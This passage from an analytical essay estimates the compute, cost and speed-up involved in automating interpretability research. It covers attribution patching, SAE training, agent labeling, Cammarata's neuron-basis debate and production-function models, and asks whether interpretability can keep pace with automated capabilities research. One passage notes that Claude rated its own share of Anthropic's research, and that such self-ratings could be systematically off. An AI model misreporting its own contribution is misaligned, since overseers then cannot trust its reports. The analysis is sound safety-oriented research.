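Researchers can avoid most of this with a gradient approximation, often called attribution patching. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as a number inside the network changes. One backward pass, the procedure that training uses to adjust parameters, gives the gradients for all activations at once. If m is the correct answer's lead over the wrong one and a is an activation, the effect of copying a from the clean run into the corrupted run is roughly

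m(patched) − m(corrupted) ≈ (a(clean) − a(corrupted)) · ∂m/∂a

The gradient ∂m/∂a comes from the corrupted run. For example, if the patch would raise a single number from 1 to 3, and the lead grows by 0.2 for each unit, the estimated effect is 0.4. Each sentence pair needs a clean run, a corrupted run and a backward pass, and the backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes. The total is therefore about four forward passes per pair, or 400 for 100 pairs, however many heads the model has.

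| For 100 sentence pairs | GPT-2 small, 15 tokens | Llama 3.3 70B, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Forward passes, exact patching | 216,000 | 512 million |
| GPU time, exact patching | 2 seconds | 50,000 hours |
| Forward-pass equivalents, approximation | 400 | 400 |
| GPU time, approximation | Less than 0.01 seconds | About 2 minutes |

The approximation assumes that the output keeps changing at the same rate throughout the patch. This is often untrue in networks, where attention weights, for instance, level off as they approach 0 or 1. Suppose a later part of the network turns an activation a into 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends, and the patch moves a from −4 to 4. The true result rises from 0.02 to 0.98, a change of 0.96. But the slope at −4 is only about 0.018, so the approximation gives a change of 8 × 0.018, or about 0.14. An underestimate this large can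 make an important component look minor.

Averaging the slope at ten points between −4 and 4 recovers the 0.96. Doing this for the whole GPT-2 search would take about 3,200 forward-pass equivalents, still far fewer than 216,000. Researchers can also use the plain approximation to pick the 20 most promising of the 2,160 combinations of head and position, then patch only those exactly, which takes about 2,400 forward-pass equivalents in total. Exact patching reveals false positives among the 20, but it misses any component that the approximation ranked too low to be included.

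For the Llama search, the approximation reduces the compute needed by a factor of more than a million, which no laboratory could match by buying hardware. Compute limited exact patching at this scale, but the approximation removed most of that limit.

### Training autoencoders and storing activations

Training a single SAE can take fairly little compute. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that training one on a language model took about 24 hours on one A100 GPU. The compute adds up when researchers want SAEs for every layer, in several sizes, trained on billions of tokens.

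*Gemma Scope* (2024) describes such an effort at Google DeepMind. The team trained more than 400 SAEs, with over 30 million features in total, on every layer of Gemma 2's 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions and some layers of the 27-billion version. Each SAE was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The project used more than 20% of the compute that OpenAI spent training GPT-3. The team writes that the expense of SAEs has limited the ambition of interpretability research.

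Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations by the usual estimate, so training Gemma Scope took at least 6 × 10²². At the GPU speed assumed above, that is about 44,000 GPU-hours, or $130,000 at $3 per hour. The true cost was probably higher, because GPUs training SAEs spend part of their time waiting for data.

The project also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. In the 9-billion-parameter model, an activation between layers has 3,584 numbers of two bytes each, so saving activations for 8 billion tokens at one point in the network takes 57 terabytes. A team can recompute activations instead, but storing them lets it train several SAEs on the same data without rerunning the language model. At two cents per gigabyte per month, a typical price for cloud storage, 20 pebibytes would cost about $450,000 a month, more than the GPU time.

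Because Google released the SAEs, other researchers can use them without paying for the training. But an SAE describes only the model it was trained on, so a new model needs a new set. Google has since trained and released another set, Gemma Scope 2. It covers all sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026).

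No developer appears to have published a comparable compute figure for a frontier model. By a rough calculation, running a model that uses a trillion parameters per token over 16 billion tokens would take about 3.2 × 10²² operations. That is half of Gemma Scope's minimum, and it excludes SAE training. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which reduces the compute proportionally. A company that trains frontier models has enough compute to do this for a few of them, but most university groups don't.

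More compute doesn't guarantee a faithful picture of the network, though. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that when an SAE's reconstruction replaces a model's activations at a single layer, the model typically predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The estimate depends on extrapolated scaling curves, and SAEs have improved since, but it explains why some researchers would rather study the network without an SAE.

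### Labeling with agents

Parkhamchuk and Payne's labeling agent, which scored about as well as Delphi, cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature. At that price, labeling whole dictionaries would cost the following:

| Features to label | At $0.39 each | At $1.70 each |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384, as in the dictionary they studied | $6,400 | $28,000 |
| 131,072, as in SAEScientist-Bench | $51,000 | $223,000 |
| 30 million, as in all of Gemma Scope | $11.7 million | $51 million |

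Labeling all of Gemma Scope this way would cost roughly 90 to 400 times the $130,000 I estimate for training it.

Many of the features probably overlap, so they wouldn't all need labels, but running the agents can clearly cost more than the SAEs.

These prices are for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. Longer investigations used 60,000 to 350,000 tokens each. Parkhamchuk and Payne considered letting the agent write any code it wanted in a notebook, but gave it a fixed set of tools instead, partly because open-ended coding would have been slower and more expensive. The compute needed to run the agent therefore restricted which experiments it could do, even though the model it studied had only about two billion parameters.

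For small circuits in small models, the agent that plans the experiments can easily cost more than the experiments. HYVE's model fees were $0.40 to $1.76 per circuit explained, while five minutes on a GPU costs 25 cents at $3 per hour.

This money pays for labels that may be wrong. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they looked at are better explained by their effect on the output, and that all the automated methods described these features wrongly. If the same share applied to a dictionary of 131,072 features, about 20,000 labels would fail to describe their features' roles. Running the agent for longer wouldn't fix them, because its scoring rule didn't reward investigating the output.

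A laboratory with a particular question can spend far less. It can give every feature a one-shot label, use the labels to find a few hundred relevant features, and send agents to investigate only those. At the highest price, 500 investigations would cost $850. However, the search may miss a relevant feature if its one-shot label is wrong.

### Cammarata's case for reading neurons directly

Researchers train SAEs because they believe that most single neurons respond to several unrelated things. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who helped establish this belief, argues in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that it rests on misread evidence. If Cammarata is right, researchers could skip SAEs and have agents study neurons directly, in what the essay calls experiments "at agentic scale".

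The older view explains puzzling neurons by superposition, the hypothesis that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same ones, because concepts that rarely occur together don't interfere much. Which concepts share a neuron would then be almost arbitrary, and researchers would have to disentangle them before they could study the network.

Much of the early evidence came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition model. One of its neurons is well known for responding to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report. In another well-known case, the model seemed to store information about cars in neurons for dogs, so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata found that no later neuron uses that combination.

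The essay's strongest evidence is an experiment on InceptionV1, whose last layer had almost no neurons that were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with architectural improvements developed since, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also easy to interpret. The smaller ones had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, whereas superposition would predict more neurons that mix unrelated concepts.

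For language models, the main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". About 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. By contrast, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started labeled GPT-2 XL's neurons in 2023 and found only about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

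Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to neurons that expand step by step to detect related things. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the first and last examples would think they were unrelated. In other cases, the confusion came from the tool, which analyzed only the preceding text. A *Titanic* neuron seemed to have unrelated functions because the tool missed that it was often predicting the word "boat".

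The 90% figure is still uncertain because, as Cammarata acknowledges, it depends on what counts as one function and on how many weak activations one includes. A chain of associations can also connect almost any two concepts, so a generous reader could find one function in a neuron that has several. A description that predicts when a neuron will activate is better evidence than one that only explains past examples.

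Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested such predictions in a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a component called a router sends each token to a few of many specialized subnetworks, or experts. Agents ran experiments on its neurons and wrote descriptions, which another model then used in three tests:

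- It predicted whether a neuron would activate in a passage, distinguishing such passages from random text with 95% accuracy.
- It simulated a neuron's strong activations. Putting the simulated values into the network repaired 73% of the damage from disabling the neuron, measured against the most that such a repair could achieve.
- It wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

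The simulation is the most convincing of the three tests because it checks whether the description preserves what the rest of the network uses. Random text is an easy comparison because it contains few near misses. A text that strongly activates a neuron doesn't show that the description covers everything else the neuron does. Tigges and colleagues also found that descriptions are less precise for weaker activations, and they concede that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

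### How other researchers responded

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), independent work done in a fellowship program at Anthropic, supports part of the argument. It examines what neurons add to a model's output. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but the neuron makes the word "John" more likely in both cases. An automated description of when the neuron activates didn't mention John.

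Shone and Dunlap also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented related concepts, so the fact was still readable, but no single neuron's label would have explained it.

The best quantitative objection concerns how many neurons a model uses at once. Tigges and colleagues found that disabling the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations on each token raised the model's prediction error, or loss, by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a team posting as inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep the increase in loss within 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also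 rose with size in the three other families of standard models without experts.

The team also disputes how sparse Goodfire's model is. Tigges and colleagues left untouched the model's shared expert, which processes every token alongside the experts that the router selects. With the shared expert included, their procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12%, still above the 7.8% that the original figure implies. This correction is moderate, and the growth with model size matters more for anyone hoping to understand a whole computation.

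Labeling all 1.3 million neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model would cost between about $500,000 and $2.3 million at the price of Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent, and it wouldn't require training an SAE. A company could afford that, but a person who spent ten seconds on each label would need almost 800 hours to read the labels of the 286,000 neurons behind one token. Explaining a particular behavior may require far fewer neurons, but a person or an agent still has to find the right ones and work out how they interact.

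This difference helps explain why experts react differently. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. Both this estimate and Cammarata's 90% could be right, since a person can know what each part responds to without knowing how the parts work together. But Hilton's number is hard to check because there is no agreed unit of understanding.

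The same report quotes Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the essay uses the word "readable" too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). Given the retrained InceptionV1, "hunch" is too harsh for image models. The 90% figure for language models still needs an outside test, which inneratom-ai has announced.

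SAEs may also remain useful if most neurons are legible. Linda Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees that these neurons probably don't use superposition, but expects something like it in the residual stream. The residual stream is the running total that each layer reads from and adds to, and it has a much greater need for compression. Researchers who want to know what information passes between layers might therefore still have to train SAEs, while those studying what an individual layer computes could save the expense.

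### Access to the weights

All these experiments require a model's weights (its parameters). Patching, SAE training and neuron audits also require access to read or change activations, which companies don't normally offer to customers using a model over the internet. Even with an unlimited budget, a university group could buy millions of answers from a closed model but still couldn't patch its attention heads.

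Research on models with public weights is limited mostly by compute. A model with a trillion parameters takes up a terabyte at one byte per parameter, so just loading it requires at least 13 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Cammarata reports similar results in models of this scale, including Kimi K3, so a well-funded outside laboratory can study very large models when it has the weights.

It's less clear whether the results apply to closed models. The LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the companies knows whether Goodfire's techniques work on non-public architectures, though its author expects at least some of them to transfer. Outsiders can't answer this question with more compute.

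The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Either arrangement could let Goodfire's researchers test their methods on models whose weights OpenAI doesn't release.

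## How much faster does the whole go when some steps speed up?

Agents speed up some parts of an interpretability project much more than others. The overall speedup depends mostly on the parts that stay slow.

### One project at a time

The computer architect Gene Amdahl described the same problem for computers in 1967. Extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can run in parallel, so the rest increasingly determines the running time. If p is the share of the original time that speeds up, and s is the factor by which it does, then

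speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies this formula to people who work with agents. The agents correspond to the processors, and the work new enough to need human thought corresponds to the part that can't run in parallel.

The table divides a project of 100 working days into five tasks, in invented proportions, and shows how many days each task takes when agents make some of them ten times faster.

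| Task | Before | Faster experiments | Faster experiments and stimuli | Everything faster except checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses | 15 | 15 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Stimuli | 15 | 15 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Experiments | 40 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Interpretation | 20 | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Checking | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total days | 100 | 64 | 50.5 | 19 |
| Speed-up | 1 | 1.56 | 1.98 | 5.3 |

Making experiments, the longest task, ten times faster speeds up the project by only 56%. Making them instant would raise that to only 67%, because the other 60 days of work would remain. In the last column, checking takes more than half of the project's time. The project still takes at least 10 days however fast the other tasks become, so it can't become more than ten times faster.

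At that point, a modest speed-up in checking helps the whole process almost as much as a huge speed-up in the other tasks. If the other four tasks became 100 times faster instead of 10, the overall speed-up would rise from 5.3 to 9.2. If they stayed at 10 and checking became four times faster, it would rise to 8.7. MechEvalAgent already checks projects about four times as fast as human experts, although it misses some of the failures they find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models both kinds of progress, with better AI getting more research out of the same compute and shrinking the share of tasks that only people can do.

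Some fields have limits that are harder to remove than those in interpretability. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) puts the maximum acceleration at about 100-fold for cognitive tasks and about 25-fold for physical ones. Interpretability researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow, so their limits come from people and compute.

Nobody appears to have measured how interpretability researchers divide their time, and there is little evidence from neighboring fields. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, assumes that coding took about half of AI researchers' time before agents, which was roughly the median answer among people Kwa asked. Grimwade's *A Week in a Scientist's Life* reports an older survey of 347 readers of a science magazine, who spent more than half their working time on experiments, writing and reading. Neel Nanda's *How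 I Think About My Research Process* divides a project into ideation, exploration, understanding and distillation. Running experiments is not a separate stage because researchers experiment both to explore and to test hypotheses.

The overall speed-up depends heavily on the share of time spent on experiments. If experiments took 20% of the time instead of 40%, making them ten times faster would speed up the whole by a factor of only 1.22. If they took 60%, the factor would be 2.17.

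Amdahl's law also assumes that the other tasks take as long as before, but agents can create extra work. In METR's trial of early-2025 tools, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), researchers labeled screen recordings of 74 programming tasks. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time coding and searching for information, and more of it reviewing the AI's output, writing prompts and waiting. Overall, tasks took them an estimated 19% longer. Agents have improved so much since then that this slowdown is weak evidence about today's tools, but people still have to review what agents produce. If checking in the example grew from 10 days to 20, the speed-up in the last column would fall from 5.3 to 3.4.

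A team can also use faster tools to do more work in the same time, an observation known as Gustafson's law. If the team in the example still spends 40 days on experiments, it can run ten times as many. Its 100-day project then includes work that would have taken 460 days with the old tools, or 4.6 times as much. Whether the team learns proportionally more depends on what the extra experiments are for.

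*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of coding agents, suggests that people do use them this way. Respondents said much of their agent use was for work outside their usual tasks, including tasks they would otherwise have put off. Asked what value the week's work had created, 59% named "experiments and learning that have not yet brought tangible value".

### Many projects at once

A laboratory with hundreds of projects cares less about how long each one takes than about how many it completes per week. Suppose its agents can produce 500 results a week, but it has enough compute for the experiments behind only 300. Its reviewers have 400 hours a week and need four hours per result, so they can check 100. The laboratory then completes

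min(500, 300, 100) = 100 checked results per week

Doubling the number of reviewer hours would raise this number to 200, but doubling the agents or GPUs would not change it. Compute becomes the bottleneck only if the laboratory has 1,200 reviewer hours or each review takes a third as long. If the laboratory uses all its compute before then, 200 unchecked results accumulate every week, or more than 10,000 a year.

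This differs from Amdahl's law because each resource does only one job. Faster experiments would shorten every project, but the reviewers would still finish 100 a week. If the same researchers did all the work, they would spend every hour saved on experiments on review, and Amdahl's law would describe the weekly total too. Real laboratories are somewhere in between, since they can train programmers to review experiments but can't reassign GPUs to that work.

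Practitioners who use agents for interpretability already call review the bottleneck, but there is little data on how much time it takes. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, 55% of the 299 respondents said they handled material from colleagues that they suspected an AI had written, and they spent an average of 1.6 hours a week on it, only about 4% of a 40-hour week. However, the survey didn't measure how long it would have taken to check this material properly.

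Surplus results can still be useful if a laboratory chooses well which ones to review. Suppose 30 of the 300 results are important. Reviewers who pick 100 at random will find about 10 of them. A filter that classifies 77% of results correctly would pass on about 23 important results and 62 others, few enough for the reviewers to check them all. Even with a filter that is 60% accurate, they would find about 14. Either filter would also discard some important results without the laboratory knowing.

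### When one input can replace another

In the throughput example, extra agents can't make up for missing compute at all. In practice they might help somewhat, for instance by designing smaller experiments or stopping unpromising ones early. Economists describe such cases with a production function, a formula that relates output to inputs. The debate on compute bottlenecks in AI research uses this one:

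Y = (aL^ρ + (1 − a)C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is research output, L is cognitive labor by people and agents, and C is compute for experiments, all measured relative to today's level. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets the relative importance of labor. The parameter ρ determines how easily one input replaces the other, which economists usually express as the elasticity of substitution:

σ = 1 / (1 − ρ)

Labor and compute are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = L^a × C^(1 − a).

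Suppose a is 0.5, labor grows tenfold and compute stays the same. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and output is 1 / (0.5/10 + 0.5) = 1.8. This is the same calculation as Amdahl's law for a project in which half the work becomes ten times faster. As σ approaches 0, the function approaches the throughput rule, in which the scarcest input sets the output.

| σ | Labor × 10 | Labor × 100 | Unlimited labor | Labor × 10, compute × 2 |
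|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit | 5.2 |

If σ is 0.5, ten times as many agents provide most of the possible gain, and a laboratory should spend further money on compute. If σ is 2, adding more agents continues to help. The last column shows that even a modest increase in compute makes the value of σ matter less.

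### Estimates for AI research

Whitfill and Wu based their two estimates, which put labor and compute on opposite sides of this line, on the spending of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They reasoned that when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a laboratory that can easily replace labor with compute will buy much more compute per employee. The elasticity σ is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute. From 27 data points, each for one company in one year, they estimated σ at 2.58.

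Their alternative model replaces compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models. With this model, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A σ of 0 would mean that extra labor is useless without more large experiments.

The two models give different results because they use different prices. A unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it. But their largest AI models grew so quickly that a single experiment near that scale became more expensive relative to wages. The companies still didn't replace such experiments with labor, so the alternative model treats compute and labor as complements.

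Neither number is reliable. Based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments used 90% of research and development compute and final training runs used 10%. An error of the same size in every year wouldn't change σ, but a ratio that shifted over time would. Whitfill and Wu also found that calculating compute prices differently lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which would mean the inputs are mild complements rather than substitutes.

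Another approach is to borrow estimates of the elasticity of substitution from the rest of the economy. According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), these range from about 0.45 to 0.87 for labor and physical capital. If labor and compute have equal weight (a = 0.5), unlimited labor with today's compute could only about double the pace of AI progress at the lower end of that range, but could increase it about a hundredfold at the upper end.

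Forethought, a research organization, expects a σ between 0.83 and 1 for AI research. It notes that most of the economic estimates come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital changed only about twofold, and that they measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter. AI researchers can also run smaller experiments, an option a washing machine factory doesn't have. And the number of experiments the world can run near the largest scale has fallen over the past decade, which should have slowed progress if such experiments were essential.

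The last point is a good objection to Whitfill and Wu's second model, but it isn't decisive, because progress might have been even faster with more large experiments. Forethought's range also rests partly on the intuition that a maximum speed-up below about 30 is implausible. But the exact value of σ matters little for moderate increases in labor. With ten times the labor, output rises 2.8-fold at a σ of 0.83 and 3.2-fold at a σ of 1.

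Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the evidence on compute bottlenecks as mixed.

Measuring the speedup of a whole company doesn't require knowing σ, but it doesn't hold compute fixed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and that METR tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

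Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI accounts for less than half of that acceleration. If agents make researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy them more compute, which then contributes to the acceleration. This effect can be large. At a σ of 0.5, multiplying labor by ten raises output to 1.8, and doubling compute as well raises it to 3.3 (last column of the table above).

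### Do the estimates apply to interpretability?

The estimate near 0 probably doesn't apply to most interpretability research. It assumes that useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, but patching GPT-2 small takes the same amount of compute however large the newest model is. Whitfill and Wu expect compute to matter less if researchers can learn enough from small experiments. Projects that need SAEs for a frontier model are closer to the research they studied.

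The weight a is also different when experiments are cheap. Cunningham and colleagues show that, for a laboratory that minimizes its costs, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which output rises when that input increases by 1%. Labor's share of spending is therefore a reasonable value for a at today's levels of labor and compute.

A researcher who works 40 hours a week at $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues paid their experts, costs $6,000 a week. One GPU running all week at $3 an hour adds about $500, or 8% of the combined cost. Eight GPUs would make up 40%. The table shows how ten times as much labor would then change output, with compute fixed.

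| Setup | Labor's weight a | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal spending on labor and compute | 0.50 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Researcher with eight GPUs | 0.60 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| Researcher with one GPU | 0.92 | 5.8 | 8.3 | 8.9 |

For the researcher with one GPU, ten times the labor raises output at least 5.8-fold at any of these values of σ. A compute bottleneck is therefore a much weaker objection to automating small interpretability experiments than to automating frontier model development.

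But these gains require ten times as much of every kind of labor, including judgment. If agents mostly supply routine labor, how well that labor can replace judgment matters more. Nobody has estimated this for interpretability. The closest evidence is Kwa's analysis of coding and all other research work at Anthropic, where contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024.

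Kwa assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly between the two. If β is the share of time they originally spent on coding, and g is how much faster AI makes it, their output rises by a factor of

U = (βg^(σ−1) + (1 − β))^(1/(σ−1))

This formula assumes researchers can move the time they save on coding to other work. For example, if coding is half of the work and becomes ten times faster, output rises 2.3-fold when σ is 0.5. It would rise only 1.8-fold if researchers produced ten times as much code and no more of anything else.

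Kwa then asks which values of σ fit an eightfold increase in code. If σ were 0.3, researchers would want little extra code even if coding became much faster. Coding would have to be about 114 times faster for them to write eight times as much, and they would now spend only 3.5% of their time on it. If σ were 0.5, coding would have to be 23 times faster and would take up 17% of their time. Kwa considers anything more extreme than that implausible and concludes that σ is at least 0.5. For values from 0.5 to 2, a researcher's output rises by an estimated factor of 2.75 to 2.91.

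The result depends on the new code being as useful as the old, but agents may write longer code for the same purpose, or code nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Kwa therefore settles on about 2.5, and some colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. Even if Kwa is right about Anthropic, in interpretability the work that remains after coding may be harder to speed up or replace.

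Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring this directly by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute, with AI labor as a cheaper substitute for human labor. It would be even cheaper to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But if a is 0.5, doubling labor alone raises output by 33% at a σ of 0.5 and by 46% at a σ of 2, a difference too small for most managers to judge. To make the difference large enough, the survey would have to ask about a tenfold increase, which few managers have seen.

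Interpretability is a good field for a randomized experiment because many projects need only one GPU. A laboratory could vary the number of agents, the GPU time and the hours of expert review across dozens of small projects. Reviewers who don't know what each project received could then rate the findings.

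## Can interpretability keep pace with automated capabilities research?

Capabilities research, the work of making AI models more able, uses the same agents as interpretability and is also speeding up. "Keeping pace" with it can mean three things:

- Equal speed-up: interpretability becomes faster by the same factor as capabilities research.
- Timely understanding: researchers understand each new model before its successor arrives.
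- Timely assurance: researchers can show that models are safe, to some required standard, before models gain a dangerous capability.

Interpretability research could speed up as much as capabilities research and still not explain models in time. Suppose a company releases a model every six months, and its interpretability team needs nine months to understand one. If AI agents double the speed of both development and interpretability, a new model arrives every three months, but understanding one takes four and a half. To finish before the next model arrives, the team would have to work three times as fast as it did without agents, and faster still if newer models are harder to understand.

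Timely assurance also depends on how much work remains. Let W be the interpretability work still needed and T the time until the dangerous capability arrives, both in months at the old pace. Researchers succeed if

W / (interpretability speed-up) ≤ T / (capabilities speed-up) + d

where d is any delay from deliberately slowing capabilities research. If W is 30, T is 24, d is 0 and both fields become twice as fast, assurance takes 15 months but the capability arrives after 12. If W is only 10, researchers succeed even if interpretability doesn't speed up at all. Nobody knows W, partly because nobody has agreed how much assurance is enough.

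### How fast capabilities research is moving

METR published two measurements of capabilities progress in November 2026. One uses a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

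Models did worse when the work required judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The failure on evaluations is a bad sign for interpretability because designing stimuli, much like designing an evaluation, requires thinking of other ways to get the same result. But Kinniment and colleagues also found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so this weakness may not last.

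The other measurement is METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on a general index of AI capability have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. It wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3 or 3.

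Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outside forecasters therefore can't tell how soon a shortage of compute might slow capabilities research.

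Anthropic has also estimated how much of this research its own model does. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies track this share, along with their oversight of agents and their use of compute. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from high-level instructions while a person supervises. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

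Anthropic based the estimate on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had Claude rate how automated they were. Claude's ratings of its own contribution could be systematically too high or too low, so the rise since February is better evidence than the 26% figure. In an extrapolation that Mowshowitz quotes, Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to automating all of it by the end of that year. This extends the trend far beyond the few months that Anthropic has measured.

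Nobody appears to have published comparable figures for interpretability. Forecasters who want to know whether the field is speeding up as much as capabilities research therefore have to compare a guess about interpretability with an uncertain measurement of capabilities research.

### Why cheap labor may help interpretability more

Capabilities researchers need a lot of compute to test their ideas, which limits how much they gain from extra labor. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much extra labor it would take to double the rate of progress. Cotra works at METR but did not work on its report or see the unredacted version. The estimate has three steps:

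1. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and compute for experiments. If the two are about equally important and compute doesn't grow faster than before, labor has to increase by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times.
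3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labor, perhaps ten times as much as without AI.

Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12, which seems to support this, but such reports are weak evidence. METR (2026) criticized a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and added that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. Kwa's estimate, based on how much code Anthropic's staff produce, was only about 2.5.

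The same increase in labor should help interpretability more. Even with Kwa's factor of 2.5, the production function Cotra uses gives a 1.6-fold rise in output when labor and compute are equally important, but a 2.3-fold rise for a researcher who needs only one GPU. According to IT之家, Anthropic says that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models. A company could therefore expand its small interpretability projects without taking much compute from other work.

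This advantage disappears if agents multiply interpretability labor less than capabilities labor. Suppose a shortage of reviewers limits the increase in useful labor to twofold in interpretability, while capabilities research gets a tenfold increase. Output then rises 1.9-fold in interpretability and 3.2-fold in capabilities research. The case for optimism therefore depends on whether agents can also do the judging and checking, or whether researchers can reduce the amount needed.

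### Giving interpretability a score

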